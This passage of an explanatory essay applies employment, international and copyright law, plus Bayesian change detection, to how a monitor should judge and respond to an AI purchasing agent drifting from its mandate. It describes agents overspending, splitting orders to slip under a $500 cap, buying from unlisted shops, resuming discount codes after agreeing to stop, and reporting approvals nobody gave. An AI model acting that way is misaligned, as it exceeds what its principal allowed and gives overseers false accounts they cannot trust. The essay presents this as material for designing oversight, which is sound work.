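Panagiota Heath taught mathematics at a university in New Orleans. She alleged that her supervisor had harassed her since 2003, for example by rewriting her exams. She took a year's leave in 2010 and said the treatment resumed when she returned. Her supervisor kept her off committees, refused to let her teach advanced classes and cut her off in meetings. More than 200 students signed a petition about it. She filed her charge in early 2013. The judge who first heard the case considered only the 300 days before the filing, found too little in them to show a hostile environment and dismissed the claim.

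That judge had used an older test with three factors: whether the acts involved the same type of discrimination, whether they were recurring or isolated, and whether an act was permanent enough to alert the employee that she should assert her rights. The judge relied only on the last factor, which courts had called perhaps the most important, and reasoned that Heath should have known to act when the harassment resumed in 2011.

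The Fifth Circuit held that *Morgan* had abolished the factor about alerting the employee. It gave a textual reason and a practical one, which was that employees should be able to try to resolve matters with their employer without rushing into litigation. The court applied three limits from its earlier decision in *Stewart*: the acts must be related, the series must be uninterrupted, and a court can still limit the claim for fairness.

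Heath's claim passed because the acts since her return were of the same type, happened fairly often and came from the same supervisor, and the university had done nothing in response to her complaints. In *Stewart*, by contrast, the employer had promptly reprimanded the harasser and moved the employee to another supervisor, which ended the series. The Fifth Circuit sent Heath's case back so that the lower court could consider the longer period, without deciding whether she had suffered unlawful harassment. Her separate claim that the university had punished her for an earlier lawsuit failed. The first judge had treated it as a claim about discrete acts, and Heath did not challenge this on appeal, so only acts within the 300 days could count. Those acts came about three years after the lawsuit, too late for their timing to suggest a link.

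Type, frequency and source also apply to agents, but source needs adjusting. All of the purchasing agent's departures come from the same agent, so their shared source adds little. A better counterpart to "the same supervisor" is the same version of the model working from the same instructions and memory. If the company replaced the model in month three, departures before and after the change may be unrelated, unless the new model copied them from the old record.

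The rule about interruptions also needs care, because an announcement that changes behavior for only a few days is not much of an interruption. In Anthropic's office shop, the agent Claudius agreed to stop handing out discount codes after an employee questioned them, but was offering them again within days. The employer in *Stewart*, by contrast, removed the cause by separating the two people. Similarly, if the purchasing manager deletes a misleading note from the agent's memory and the departures stop for two months, later ones probably belong to a new series.

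### A pay gap built up over years

It can be hard to tell whether an act is complete in itself or part of a series, and pay is the classic example. Lilly Ledbetter worked at a Goodyear tyre plant in Alabama from 1979 to 1998. Her raises depended on her supervisors' evaluations, and she alleged that several supervisors had marked her down because she was a woman. According to the ABA Journal, she said she earned $6,000 less in her last year than the lowest-paid man in the same job.

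Small differences in raises can produce a gap like that. If men get 4% a year and a woman gets 3%, after nineteen years her pay is (1.03/1.04)¹⁹, or about 83%, of theirs. A difference of one percentage point in any single year would not prove anything.

In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co., Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that each pay decision is a discrete act with its own deadline for complaint. A jury had found for Ledbetter, but Goodyear argued that she had complained too late. She had 180 days to complain, so the Court looked at what Goodyear had done since 26 September 1997. Goodyear had made two decisions about her pay in that time, both refusing a raise, and the appeals court found too little evidence that either was discriminatory. Ledbetter argued that every smaller pay cheque was a new violation. The majority answered that her claim required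 an intent to discriminate, and that this intent lay behind the earlier decisions, not the recent cheques that carried out their effects.

The Court had reasoned the same way in 1977 about a flight attendant whose airline had forced her to resign because she married. She missed the deadline to complain. When the airline later rehired her, it treated her as a new employee, and the lost seniority reduced her pay. The Court held that the loss was a lasting effect of the old wrong, not a new wrong.

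Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, argued that pay gaps often arise "in small increments", so that cause for suspicion develops only over time, and that employees often cannot see what others earn (quoted in NWSidebar's *I Dissent*, 2020). A deadline that runs separately from each decision therefore tends to expire before the employee has a case. On the employers' side, a lawyer for the US Chamber of Commerce told the Washington Post (2007) that a ruling for Ledbetter could have brought companies to court over decades-old claims.

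Congress sided with the dissent. Under the *Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009*, an unlawful pay practice occurs every time an employer pays someone under a discriminatory decision, so each pay cheque starts a new period for filing a charge. Employers keep some protection because Title VII limits back pay to the two years before a charge.

The dispute matters for an agent that makes one bad decision with lasting effects. Suppose that in month one the purchasing agent places a standing order with an unlisted shop for a box of gloves every week. The monitor would record one departure, in month one, if it followed the *Ledbetter* majority, and one for each delivery, or about 22 by the end of month five, if it followed the 2009 Act. The right count depends on what the monitor is judging. It should count the standing order once when judging whether the agent is getting worse, because the agent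 made only one decision. It should count the deliveries when judging whether the agent is breaking its mandate now, because the company is still paying for them and the agent could cancel at any time.

The *Ledbetter* majority allowed an exception for pay structures that are discriminatory from the start. Each cheque issued under such a structure is a new violation. The agent that leaves delivery charges out of the $500 cap similarly applies the same wrong rule to every order, so even on the majority's reasoning, each order over the cap would count as a new violation.

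### Two rules written for accumulation

In these cases, courts had to decide how a law on filing dates applied to a series of acts. Other rules deal with accumulation directly.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted its articles on the responsibility of states in 2001. Article 15 covers composite acts, meaning a series of acts or omissions "defined in aggregate as wrongful". A composite violation occurs when the latest act, together with the others, is enough to constitute it. The violation then extends back to the first act in the series and continues for as long as the acts go on.

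In the commentary that the United Nations publishes with the article, the Commission explains why the violation dates from the first act. The status of that act is unclear until enough others have followed to form a series. If the violation covered only the period after that point, the prohibition would lose much of its effect. The act that completes the violation need not be the last, and an interrupted series can still count if enough of it took place. How many acts are enough depends on the wording and purpose of the obligation.

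Suppose the purchasing manager writes into the mandate that more than thirty departures in any six months are a violation. The agent has made 28 by the end of month four, so its third departure in month five is the 31st and completes the violation. The violation then dates from the agent's first departure in month one. This date follows from the mandate and does not depend on the statistical estimate of when the agent's behaviour changed.

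Article 15 also says that if an obligation did not yet exist when the conduct began, the series starts with the first act after the obligation came into force. If the manager adds her limit only at the start of month three, the monitor counts 8 + 10 + 12 = 30 departures by the end of month five. A violation requires more than thirty, so there is none yet. The ten earlier departures can still serve as evidence, for instance of what the agent was trying to do.

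The article applies only where the obligation concerns conduct as a whole. The Commission's examples include genocide and apartheid, which differ in kind from the individual killings or acts of discrimination that make them up. The commentary contrasts these with *Ireland v. United Kingdom*, in which Ireland complained of a practice of ill-treating detainees in Northern Ireland. The European Court of Human Rights held that the practice was an accumulation of similar breaches, not a separate violation. But because the breaches formed a practice, Ireland did not have to show that the victim of each incident had first tried the local courts. A manager who shows that an agent habitually splits orders can similarly ask the agent to stop without arguing about every order.

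A series of acts can also be needed as proof, even when one act is enough for a violation. In the commentary's example, a single act of racial discrimination by a state is wrongful, but it may take many similar acts to show that the reason was race. Similarly, two orders of $450 on the same day might meet two separate needs, but four such pairs in five months are hard to explain that way. The repetition helps prove that the agent was splitting orders, and the manager can then object to each split order as a violation in itself.

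The articles are not a treaty. One international criminal tribunal used them with caution in 2002, noting that they do not bind states.

The EU has a more mechanical rule for computer failures in finance. Banks and other financial firms must report major incidents to their regulators. Under Article 8 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772*, several incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if they have occurred at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such groups every month, although the smallest are exempt.

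An incident can count as major if it affects a critical service and crosses two of several thresholds, which include more than two hours of downtime for important systems and an effect on more than 10% of the service's customers. Suppose a bank's payment service fails three times in four months, each time for 50 minutes and for a different 4% of its customers. No single failure crosses either threshold. If the same faulty update caused all three, the bank can add them up to 150 minutes and 12% of customers, which makes one major incident. If the causes were a power cut, a worn-out disk and a typing mistake, the bank has three minor incidents.

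The Commission reasons that recurring incidents with a similar cause can reveal serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. The total therefore matters partly as evidence about the firm, as well as for the harm done. Springlex's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024) uses the same three-part structure in a parallel rule for other sectors.

The EU rule for banks adds together failures that share a cause. The British rule on penalty points normally counts only the worst offence a driver commits on one occasion, to prevent excessive punishment for a single incident. The EU rule is more useful to a monitor because it exposes underlying faults, which will keep causing departures until they are repaired.

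The six-month window has the same weakness as any sliding window. A fault that causes one failure every seven months never counts as recurring.

### A test for monitors

A monitor can combine these rules into a test with four parts. A series of departures is a composite violation if:

1. the departures are related, meaning that they strain the same part of the mandate in a similar way and recur;
2. they have an apparent common cause in the agent or its set-up;
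3. together they are serious enough that the principal would not have permitted the whole series;
4. at least one of them is recent, and nothing has ended the series since.

The requirement of a recent act and the relation between departures both come from *Morgan* and *Heath*. The common cause comes from the EU rule. A clear common cause can make up for a weak relation. For example, if a memory summary drops the entire mandate, the agent may overspend, use unlisted shops and split orders at once. These departures concern different parts of the mandate, but restoring the mandate to the summary would correct them all.

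The common cause must lie with the agent, and it must be apparent but need not be proven. Nine purchases made during a supplier's closure also have a common cause, but the manager learns about the supplier from it rather than about the agent.

Judging seriousness raises the puzzle of the small step again, which the third part is worded to address. The manager should ask whether she would have approved the whole series if the agent had requested it on the first day, with the numbers and amounts filled in, rather than whether one more departure would matter. Some requests will still be borderline, but she can refuse a request for forty departures without knowing which of them is one too many.

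To apply the test to the agent's 40 departures, suppose the log shows that it made 24 purchases from unlisted shops. It made nine of them in the week when an approved supplier was closed. It made the other 15, most recently last week, from a single shop, which is labeled the "usual supplier" in a note in its memory.

| Departures | Related | Common cause in the agent | Would she have permitted the series? | Composite violation |
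| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 overspends, $120 in total | Yes | None apparent | Probably | No |
| 9 purchases during the closure | Yes | No, the supplier was closed | Probably | No |
| 15 purchases from the "usual supplier" | Yes | The note in its memory | No | Yes |
| 4 split orders of about $900 each | Yes | Possibly a habit of avoiding the cap | No, not even one | Not needed |

The fifteen purchases are the clearest composite violation. Any one of them would pass as a convenience, but together they add a thirteenth supplier to the manager's list of twelve without her agreement. Following Article 15, the violation would date from the first purchase.

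Each split order is a violation when it happens, like one of Morgan's discrete acts, because the manager expected the agent never to split an order to get under the cap. The number of split orders matters for proof and for the response. A monitor that waited for a series of them before objecting would repeat the mistake of waiting for a trend before objecting to the PlayStation.

The result for the other thirty-six departures depends on how the monitor groups them. In a single group, the fifteen purchases would have made the overspends and the closure week look worse than they were. If the monitor had split the purchases by product, into gloves, screws and drill bits, each group might have looked too small to mention. Grouping by cause limits the monitor's freedom to choose groups that change the result, and the monitor should record its groups before it adds up their seriousness.

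By the end of month five, the agent that leaves out delivery charges has exceeded the cap on sixty orders because of one misreading, which it still applies. Whether that is a violation depends on the third part. If the average excess is $15, the manager would have had to permit an extra $900 over five months. She may well say she always thought of the cap as a limit on the goods alone, in which case she should correct the wording rather than the agent.

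### Where the comparison with law fails

In *Morgan*, *Heath* and *Ledbetter*, the courts were deciding which old acts an employee could still sue over despite the filing deadline. The employee had to prove separately that the acts were unlawful. A manager has no filing deadline and can consider the purchasing agent's first order whenever she likes. Unlike the rule it comes from, the fourth part of the test therefore serves to separate a series that she can still stop from one that belongs in the record.

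O'Connor's worry about lost evidence also has less force when an agent's log is complete, because its orders from the first month are as easy to read as yesterday's. But the log may not include an approval that the manager gave over the phone, and her memory of the call fades over time.

A larger difference is that *Ledbetter* depended on who had intended what and when, and nobody can yet establish what a language model intends in that sense. The test asks about causes instead. International law offers some support for this, because the Commission's articles take no general position on wrongful intent. They define a breach as conduct that does not conform to an obligation, although particular obligations, such as the one on genocide, do require intent. A principal who gives a mandate also usually cares about conformity. A manager wants the orders to go to approved suppliers whether the agent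 has forgotten the list or is ignoring it.

The parties' roles also differ. In *Stewart*, the employer that ended the series was the defendant, and the rule rewarded it for stepping in. The purchasing manager who corrects her agent is the injured party, so a rule that erased the earlier departures after each correction would penalise her for speaking up. After a correction, the monitor should start a new series to judge whether the correction worked, and keep the old one in case the same cause returns.

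A finding against an employer can also lead to damages and harm its reputation, so courts demand a good deal of proof. The manager may only need to delete a note and clarify an instruction after a finding against an agent, so she can accept weaker evidence of a common cause than a court would, as long as the consequence is easy to reverse. She needs stronger evidence if she intends to shut the agent down or claim money back from its supplier.

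Legislators and treaty drafters had also decided that certain patterns of conduct were wrong before any court had to count the acts. By the Commission's reasoning, the obligation has to determine how many acts make a violation, but most mandates contain only rules for single actions, such as a cap and a list. The manager can add the missing rule in one sentence, for example that more than ten purchases from unlisted shops in any six months are a violation unless she has approved them. Under that rule, the fifteen purchases from the "usual supplier" would have become a violation at the eleventh, and nobody would have had to guess what she would have permitted.

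## What follows from waiting too long to object

Suppose the monitor noticed the agent's first purchase from the "usual supplier" in month one, logged it and told nobody until month five. The manager now wants to treat all fifteen purchases as a violation. Someone could argue that five months of silence settled the matter. Courts often hear this argument and have several doctrines for it. The most relevant here is laches, a defence against a claimant whose unjustified delay harmed the other side.

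### The two elements of laches

Laches is a defence from the courts of equity, which ordered people to do or stop doing something, while courts of law mostly awarded damages. Under the usual definition, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Costello v. United States* (1961), the party using the defence has to prove that the claimant lacked diligence and that the delay caused prejudice, or harm, to the party using it.

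Frank Costello became a US citizen in 1925 after swearing that he worked in real estate, when he was in fact a large-scale bootlegger. The government first tried to revoke his citizenship in 1952, 27 years later. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the government had been too slow, because the delay had not harmed Costello's defence. His evidence of real estate deals came almost entirely from public records, which still existed. The officials who had handled his application were dead, but they had known only what he told them about his work. If anything, the delay had hurt the government, because some of its witnesses no longer remembered the details.

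Losing his citizenship would still hurt Costello, who had lived in the country for more than 65 years. The Court treated this as a separate matter from harm to his defence, and held that he had never had a right to a citizenship he obtained by fraud. (It only assumed for the sake of argument that laches could apply, because courts generally don't allow the defence against the government.)

A much shorter delay can be too long. In 2012, a federal court in Virginia refused to help Rick Perry and other presidential candidates who challenged a rule about who could collect signatures for them. They could have sued the previous summer but waited until after the December filing deadline, and by then the case was disrupting the printing of absentee ballots.

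The manager's five-month delay therefore proves little by itself. If the log is complete and nobody has made plans that depend on the purchases, the delay has not caused the harm that laches requires.

### Time limits, waiver, estoppel and acquiescence

Laches is easy to confuse with other defences that also involve a claimant who did not act.

| Defence | What the other side has to show | Must it show harm? |
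| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed time limit | The set period has run out | No |
| Laches | The claimant delayed unreasonably | Yes, from the delay |
| Waiver | The claimant intentionally gave up a known right | Generally not |
| Estoppel | The claimant misled it, and it relied on that | Yes, from relying |
| Acquiescence | The claimant knew of the breach and let it continue as if consenting | Courts differ |

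A statute of limitations, which sets a fixed time limit, has much the same purpose as laches. But as Ostroff (2015) explains, the time limit applies rigidly, while laches depends on the facts of each case.

Waiver depends on what the right-holder did, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. Sundance, Inc.* (2022) illustrates. Robyn Morgan (not the Morgan in the Amtrak case) worked at a Taco Bell franchise and had agreed to take any employment dispute to private arbitration. She sued over overtime pay instead, and the franchise owner, Sundance, at first defended the lawsuit as if there were no such agreement, but later asked for arbitration. According to NAAG, the lower courts asked whether Sundance had acted inconsistently with its right to arbitrate and whether this had harmed Morgan. The Supreme Court unanimously dropped the question about harm. According to Oyez's summary of the ruling,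 federal courts generally do not ask about harm when they decide whether someone has waived a right.

If the purchasing manager reads about three orders over $500 and replies that they are fine, she has waived her objection to those orders, even if nobody relied on her reply. She has not waived her objection to orders she never read about, because she did not know she had an objection to give up.

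Estoppel is about misleading someone. If she tells a shop that the company will keep buying from it, and the shop therefore buys extra stock, the shop may be able to hold her to her word. Estoppel doesn't require delay, so this can happen within a day. Acquiescence lies between waiver and estoppel. It applies when she knows about the purchases, could easily stop them, and behaves in a way that others reasonably take as consent.

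### A new clock for each new act

The purchasing agent keeps making new departures, so the manager needs to know whether her silence about old ones affects her right to object to the next. The Supreme Court addressed a similar copyright question in a dispute over the film *Raging Bull*.

Frank Petrella wrote a screenplay about the boxer Jake LaMotta and registered it in 1963. MGM released the film in 1980. Petrella's daughter Paula renewed the copyright in 1991, and in 1998 her lawyer told MGM that the film infringed it. Two years of letters followed, and then nothing happened until she sued in January 2009. Copyright law gave her three years to sue, so she asked for relief only for acts since January 2006. The lower courts dismissed the whole case for laches because she had waited 18 years.

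The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Ginsburg (2014) explained for the majority in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, Inc.* that each time MGM copied or distributed the film, it committed a new wrong with its own three-year limit for suing. Petrella's delay already counted against her under that limit, because MGM kept its profits from before 2006. Judges had developed laches for claims without a time limit, and they could not use it to shorten one that Congress had set.

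MGM argued that a copyright owner should not be able to wait to see whether a film makes money before suing. Ginsburg replied that a rule of "sue soon, or forever hold your peace" would force owners to sue over trivial infringements in case the infringements grew. An infringement may do too little harm to be worth a lawsuit, or may even help the owner, as a fan site can.

The same reasoning supports a manager who does not object to a $506 order. If one month's silence made later overspends acceptable, she would have to object to every small departure to keep the cap in force. The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) also noted that barring Petrella's suit would effectively have given MGM a free licence for the rest of the copyright term. A rule that made silence binding would similarly permit the agent's future overspends as well as its past ones.

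Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, thought separate clocks favored owners too much. An owner could wait twenty years while someone else took the risk, sue once the work made money, and sue again every three years. In the 18 years Petrella waited, MGM had spent millions on the film, and three key witnesses had died or become unavailable. The majority answered that an owner who wins will probably get an order against further copying, which leaves little to sue over three years later. It added that lost evidence is at least as likely to hurt the owner, who has to prove the infringement.

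Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the rule to patents in *SCA Hygiene Products Aktiebolag v. First Quality Baby Products, LLC* (2017). SCA wrote to First Quality in 2003 to say that First Quality's incontinence products infringed an SCA patent. First Quality replied that an older patent of its own made SCA's invalid. SCA did not write again about the patent and, without telling First Quality, asked the patent office to re-examine it. The office upheld the patent in 2007, and SCA sued in 2010. The Court held, by seven votes to one, that laches could not bar damages for infringements in the six years before a suit.

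Breyer dissented again, this time alone. He argued that a patent owner gains by waiting, because a company that has built its business on a technology may find it expensive to switch, even if switching would once have been cheap. First Quality had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in the meantime. Patent law also lacks the rule that lets a copyright defendant deduct its expenses from the profits it must hand over. The majority left these policy concerns to Congress, but noted that estoppel still protects a company that a patent owner has tricked into investing.

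Delay can still limit what a court orders. Ginsburg describes a case in which the owners of a copyrighted architectural design knew a developer was using it but did not try to stop the project until the developer had built more than 168 homes, 109 of them occupied. The owners could pursue their claim, but they could not have the homes demolished. A manager who objects late may likewise have to accept a part the workshop has already built into a machine, though she can still forbid the agent to buy another.

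**A claim about a whole series of acts is more exposed to laches than claims about separate acts.** In the Amtrak case, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed one recent act to bring years of earlier harassment into a claim. To balance this, it let an employer facing a long-delayed claim raise laches, using the same two elements as in Costello's case, as the opinion on FindLaw shows. The Court later explained that laches can limit a claim that would otherwise revive old acts, but does not bar claims for separate wrongs that are each within the time limit.

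If the manager objects only to this month's purchases from the "usual supplier", her earlier silence hardly matters. But if she treats all fifteen departures as one violation dating from month one, it is fair to ask why nobody objected to the first and whether the delay harmed anyone.

### When tolerated conduct changes a contract

Suppose one of the approved suppliers has to deliver by Friday but for five months has delivered the following Monday. The company knew the deliveries were late and could have objected, but it accepted and paid for the goods each time without complaint. Under the New York code's course-of-performance rule, this conduct can help show that the company waived the Friday deadline. Rejecting next Monday's delivery without warning would then be risky.

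The company can usually restore the deadline. Under American sales law, a party can withdraw a waiver for future deliveries by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on the waiver to make changes so significant that withdrawing it would be unjust. For example, the supplier may have sold the van it used on Fridays.

To prevent this problem, many contracts include a no-waiver clause, which lets a party that overlooks one breach still enforce the term later. These clauses help, but many American courts hold that the parties can waive the clause itself by their conduct. A company that accepts late deliveries for years and repeatedly says they are acceptable may not be able to rely on the clause.

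The purchasing manager could put a similar clause in the agent's mandate: "No departure becomes permitted because nobody objected to it. Only I can change this mandate, in writing." The agent would then have a clear instruction, and the monitor could check which approvals count. The clause does not bind an outside shop that has never seen the mandate.

### Does a monitor's silence make a departure permitted?

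The argument that silence settled the matter has three premises:

1. The monitor knew about the departure.
2. The monitor could consent to it on the principal's behalf.
3. Someone relied on the monitor's silence.

If all three are true, the argument goes, the principal can no longer object.

A monitor can read a record without noticing the departures in it. It will miss a split order if it checks each order separately. It may also log every purchase from an unlisted shop without noticing that fifteen of them form a series.

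If only actual knowledge counted, a company would be better off with a worse monitor. Laches avoids this because it requires diligence, so what a claimant should have known also counts. Waiver applies only to a right the person actually knew about. A careless monitor can therefore weaken the manager's position against someone harmed by the delay, but its carelessness is not evidence that she agreed to anything.

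In the example, the monitor logged the first purchase, so the dispute is about whether it could consent. A monitor that only reports problems has no power to change the mandate, just as a store detective who watches a theft without stepping in has not given the goods away. Ratification also requires a conscious decision by a principal who knows the facts, and the manager did not know them.

Some monitors can give permission. The classifier in Claude Code stands in for the user's permission, so when it lets a tool call through, the agent may go ahead. Seymour Cash, the agent that Anthropic put in charge of its office shop, could approve discounts and often did. A manager can also give a monitor this power by telling the workshop that any order the monitor doesn't flag is fine. In all these cases, if someone complains about an action the monitor let through, the agent can rightly answer that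 it had permission. This doesn't mean the mandate has changed, because permission for one order over $500 leaves the cap in place for the next.

A defender of the argument could add that a company should bear the consequences of its own monitor's failures. American agency law generally treats what an agent learns in its work as known to its principal, but it does this to settle the principal's dealings with outsiders. It is unclear whether the rule covers software monitors. If it does, the shop that sold the gloves might be able to use it against the company, but the company's own purchasing agent could not. *Costello* is less helpful to the manager than it seems, because the U.S. Supreme Court said there that officials' negligence should not deprive the public of its rights, and private companies have no such protection.

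The third premise fails for the agent itself. The law protects people from old claims partly so that they can plan their lives and businesses, an interest lawyers call repose. A purchasing agent has not invested savings or turned down other work because nobody objected. It may make more departures because it copies the ones in its record, but this effect of silence on its behaviour is not a loss to the agent.

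One reply is that AI systems may have interests. Nobody has settled whether they do, and the law does not currently recognise a claim to repose for them. Even if it did, telling the agent to use approved suppliers from now on would not punish it for the past. Defenders of the argument could also drop the third premise, since waiver does not require reliance. They would then have to prove that the manager intentionally gave up her objection, and the monitor's silence cannot prove that.

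A more modest and better argument is that silence can still be evidence of what the manager wants. An agent has to infer its principal's unstated wishes, and it can learn something about how strictly she means the cap from five months without a complaint.

How much the agent can learn from her silence depends on how many of the overspends she saw. Suppose the agent starts out thinking it equally likely that she minds small overspends and that she doesn't, and that if she minds them, she objects to 90% of those she sees. If she sees every order, a single overspend without an objection raises the chance that she doesn't mind to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. If the monitor passes on only 5% of overspends, the chance that she would object to any one of them, if she minds, is 4.5%. After all twelve overspends without an objection, the chance that she doesn't mind is 1/(1 + 0.955¹²), or about 63%.

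An agent usually doesn't know how much its principal reads, so it should give silence little weight. It can also ask the principal, and the purchasing agent can settle its question this way with one message. Similarly, the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that MGM could have asked a court to settle whether it was infringing, instead of waiting for Petrella to sue.

### People who relied on the agent

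Customers, suppliers and colleagues are in a different position, because they can lose money or time by relying on what an agent did. Suppose the unlisted shop has bought six months' worth of gloves to fill the agent's standing order, and a mechanic has stopped keeping his own supply. Neither can see the mandate, but if the company's conduct gave the shop good reason to think the agent had authority to order, the company will probably have to pay for the agent's orders.

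The company may also have to answer for what an agent tells people. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its website chatbot's wrong answer about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers.

These claims do not make the departures permitted. The manager can pay the shop for past deliveries, give it a few weeks' notice and still record every purchase as a departure. The case of the 109 occupied homes ended similarly. The residents kept their homes, but the owners of the design could still try to prove infringement.

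How much protection someone deserves depends on what they knew. An employee who paid the discounted price that the shop agent Claudius offered had no particular reason to doubt it. The journalist who forged board minutes to make everything free could not claim to have been misled.

### What a monitor can learn from laches

When the monitor first sees a kind of departure, it should record the date, the order, what it understood at the time and whether it told the manager. In the example, the log would show that the monitor saw the first purchase from the "usual supplier" in month one and that the manager heard about it in month five. Anyone reading the log could then tell a delay by the monitor from a decision by the manager to let the purchases continue.

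A mild early objection is enough, such as a line in a weekly summary that reads "three orders over $500, not approved, no action needed yet". Petrella benefited from a similar step. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that she had told MGM about her claim before it spent millions on a new edition of the film, so MGM knew the risk it was taking.

But a single objection followed by a long silence can mislead people. SCA warned First Quality in a 2003 letter and then said nothing for seven years, which gave First Quality grounds to argue that SCA had dropped the matter. The trial court accepted this estoppel defence, but the appeals court sent it back because the facts were in dispute. The monitor should therefore mark each objection as open until the manager approves the departure or the agent corrects it, and repeat the open ones in later summaries. The monitor should also note in every summary that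 an item's absence from the list does not mean anyone has approved it.

Evidence disappears with time. If the company deletes logs after 90 days, by the end of month five it has lost the record of ten of the forty departures. These include the first purchase from the "usual supplier", which began the composite violation. The monitor can prevent this by copying the relevant entries when it first notices a problem. It should also copy any approvals, since the agent or a colleague may need them to show that the manager agreed.

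Undoing the departures also becomes more expensive. Suppose the agent buys from the "usual supplier" three times a month, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days. If the company objected at the end of month one, it could return all three purchases. At the end of month five, it could return only three of the fifteen. By then the workshop may also have installed a dispenser that fits only that shop's glove boxes, so switching back to the approved supplier would mean replacing the dispenser too.

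## When a monitor should speak up

Waiting lets harm build up and evidence disappear, but a needless objection also does harm. If the monitor can estimate the probability that an agent has drifted from its mandate, it can weigh the expected harm of waiting against that of objecting.

### Comparing the costs of two errors

Let p be the probability that the drift is real. Suppose that acting now saves L if it is real and costs C if it is not. On average, acting pays when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

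p > C/(C + L).

Suppose a question to the purchasing manager would save $950 if the agent has drifted and waste $50 of her time if it has not. The monitor should ask once p, the probability that the agent has drifted, exceeds 50/1,000, or 5%. If halting the agent would save the same $950, but a needless halt would cost $2,000 by leaving mechanics waiting for parts, the monitor should halt it only once p exceeds 2,000/2,950, or about 68%.

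L is the harm prevented minus the cost of intervening. Asking the question takes $50 of the manager's time even when the drift is real, so it has to prevent $1,000 of harm to save $950. If a halt holds up the workshop whether or not the drift is real, it has to prevent $2,950 of harm.

Both thresholds compare a response with doing nothing. But if a question and a halt would each save $950, the question is always the better choice because it costs less. A halt has to save more than a question to be worth considering. It might do so when the manager is away until Monday and the agent would otherwise keep buying all weekend. The monitor should move from a milder response (1) to a stronger one (2) when

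p > (C₂ − C₁) / ((C₂ − C₁) + (L₂ − L₁)).

The table applies this to three responses, with invented amounts.

| Response | Saves if the drift is real | Costs if it is not | Better than nothing above | Better than the milder response above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line in the weekly summary | $99 | $1 | 1% | – |
| Question to the manager | $950 | $50 | 5% | 5.4% |
| Pause until she replies | $2,900 | $2,000 | 41% | 50% |

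At 45%, a monitor that compared a pause only with silence would stop the agent, although a question would do better.

The monitor can also ask the agent why it placed an order, which takes almost no effort. The agent may cite an approval that the monitor can look up in the log. The answer alone is not proof, since agents have reported approvals that nobody gave.

A report to someone outside the company, such as a customer or regulator, doesn't fit in the table because much of the saving goes to other people. A company that counted only its own costs would report too rarely, which is one reason the law requires some reports.

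### From an alarm to a probability

An alarm does not come with a value for p. That depends on how common drift is, as well as on the agent's record. Suppose 5% of a company's purchasing agents have jumped to a departure rate of 6%, and the rest are still at 2%. In a month of 200 orders, a drifted agent makes six or more departures about 98% of the time, and a sound one about 21% of the time. Among the agents with six or more, the share that has drifted is

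(0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.21) ≈ 20%.

That justifies asking a question but not pausing the agent. Twelve or more departures occur in about 54% of a drifted agent's months and 0.08% of a sound agent's, so the share of such months that come from drifted agents rises to 97%. At that count, the monitor should pause the agent.

If only 0.5% of agents had drifted, six departures would put the probability that this agent had drifted at about 2%, which is enough for a line in the summary. A company that has just upgraded its model, or changed how its software condenses an agent's memory, has reason to assume that a higher share have drifted and should ask sooner.

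### Shiryaev's problem

The cost rule assumes that the monitor must speak up now or never. The monitor can usually wait for another order, which brings more evidence but gives a drifted agent time to do more harm. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev worked out how to balance the two in the early 1960s.

His formulation treats the moment of change, ν, as random. In the usual version, each observation has the same small chance ρ of being the first one after the change. A detector that raises its alarm at time τ should minimise

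P(τ < ν) + c × E[(τ − ν)⁺],

a criterion that *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2019) also uses. The first term is the probability of a false alarm. The second is the average delay, with early alarms counted as zero delay, multiplied by a penalty c for each observation. Lorden's approach guards against the worst possible change point, while Shiryaev's averages over all of them and therefore needs an estimate of ρ.

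Shiryaev proved that the best detector keeps track of the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when this probability reaches a fixed threshold. It is easiest to update as odds, O = p/(1 − p):

Oₙ = (Oₙ₋₁ + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × (probability of the latest order at 6% / its probability at 2%).

A departure roughly triples the odds of drift, and a clean order lowers them by about 4%. Suppose ρ is 1 in 2,000, so the purchasing agent's rate jumps once every ten months on average. After a long run of clean orders, the probability of drift is about 1.2%. The table shows what happens if every tenth order from then on is a departure.

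| Departure | Probability of drift |
| --- | --- |
| 1st | 4% |
| 2nd | 8% |
| 3rd | 17% |
| 4th | 30% |
| 5th | 47% |
| 6th | 65% |

Under the thresholds in the cost table, the agent would appear in the weekly summary even before its first departure, since 1.2% is already above the 1% threshold. The monitor would ask the manager after the second departure and pause the agent after the sixth. The manager would have about six days to reply before the pause.

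Those thresholds still leave out the value of waiting. Suppose each order after a jump costs the company $1 on average. Waiting for one more order then loses $1 if the agent has already drifted. If it hasn't, there is a chance ρ that it drifts with that very order, and an alarm that would have been false becomes true, which saves C. Waiting is therefore better as long as

p × 1 < (1 − p) × ρ × C,

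or in other words, while the odds are below ρC. For a pause with C = $2,000, ρC is 1, so the monitor should never pause the agent below a probability of 50%. For a $50 question, the limit is about 2.4%. *Bayesian quickest detection problems for some diffusion processes* (2010) proves the same kind of limit for measurements that arrive continuously. The best threshold may lie above the limit, because further orders may also show that the suspicion was wrong.

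A company that cannot quantify the harm from delay can set the threshold by the rate of false alarms it will accept. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that a threshold of 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. A monitor that pauses an agent only when the probability that drift has begun reaches 95% therefore has at most a 5% chance of pausing it before drift begins.

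The guarantee depends on ρ, which nobody knows for a new kind of agent. The odds are almost proportional to ρ, so if its true value is a tenth of the monitor's estimate, a reported probability of 50% should be about 9%, and the monitor would pause an agent when it should only ask. A CUSUM doesn't need an estimate of ρ, but the cost rule can't use its total directly.

### Harm that nobody can undo

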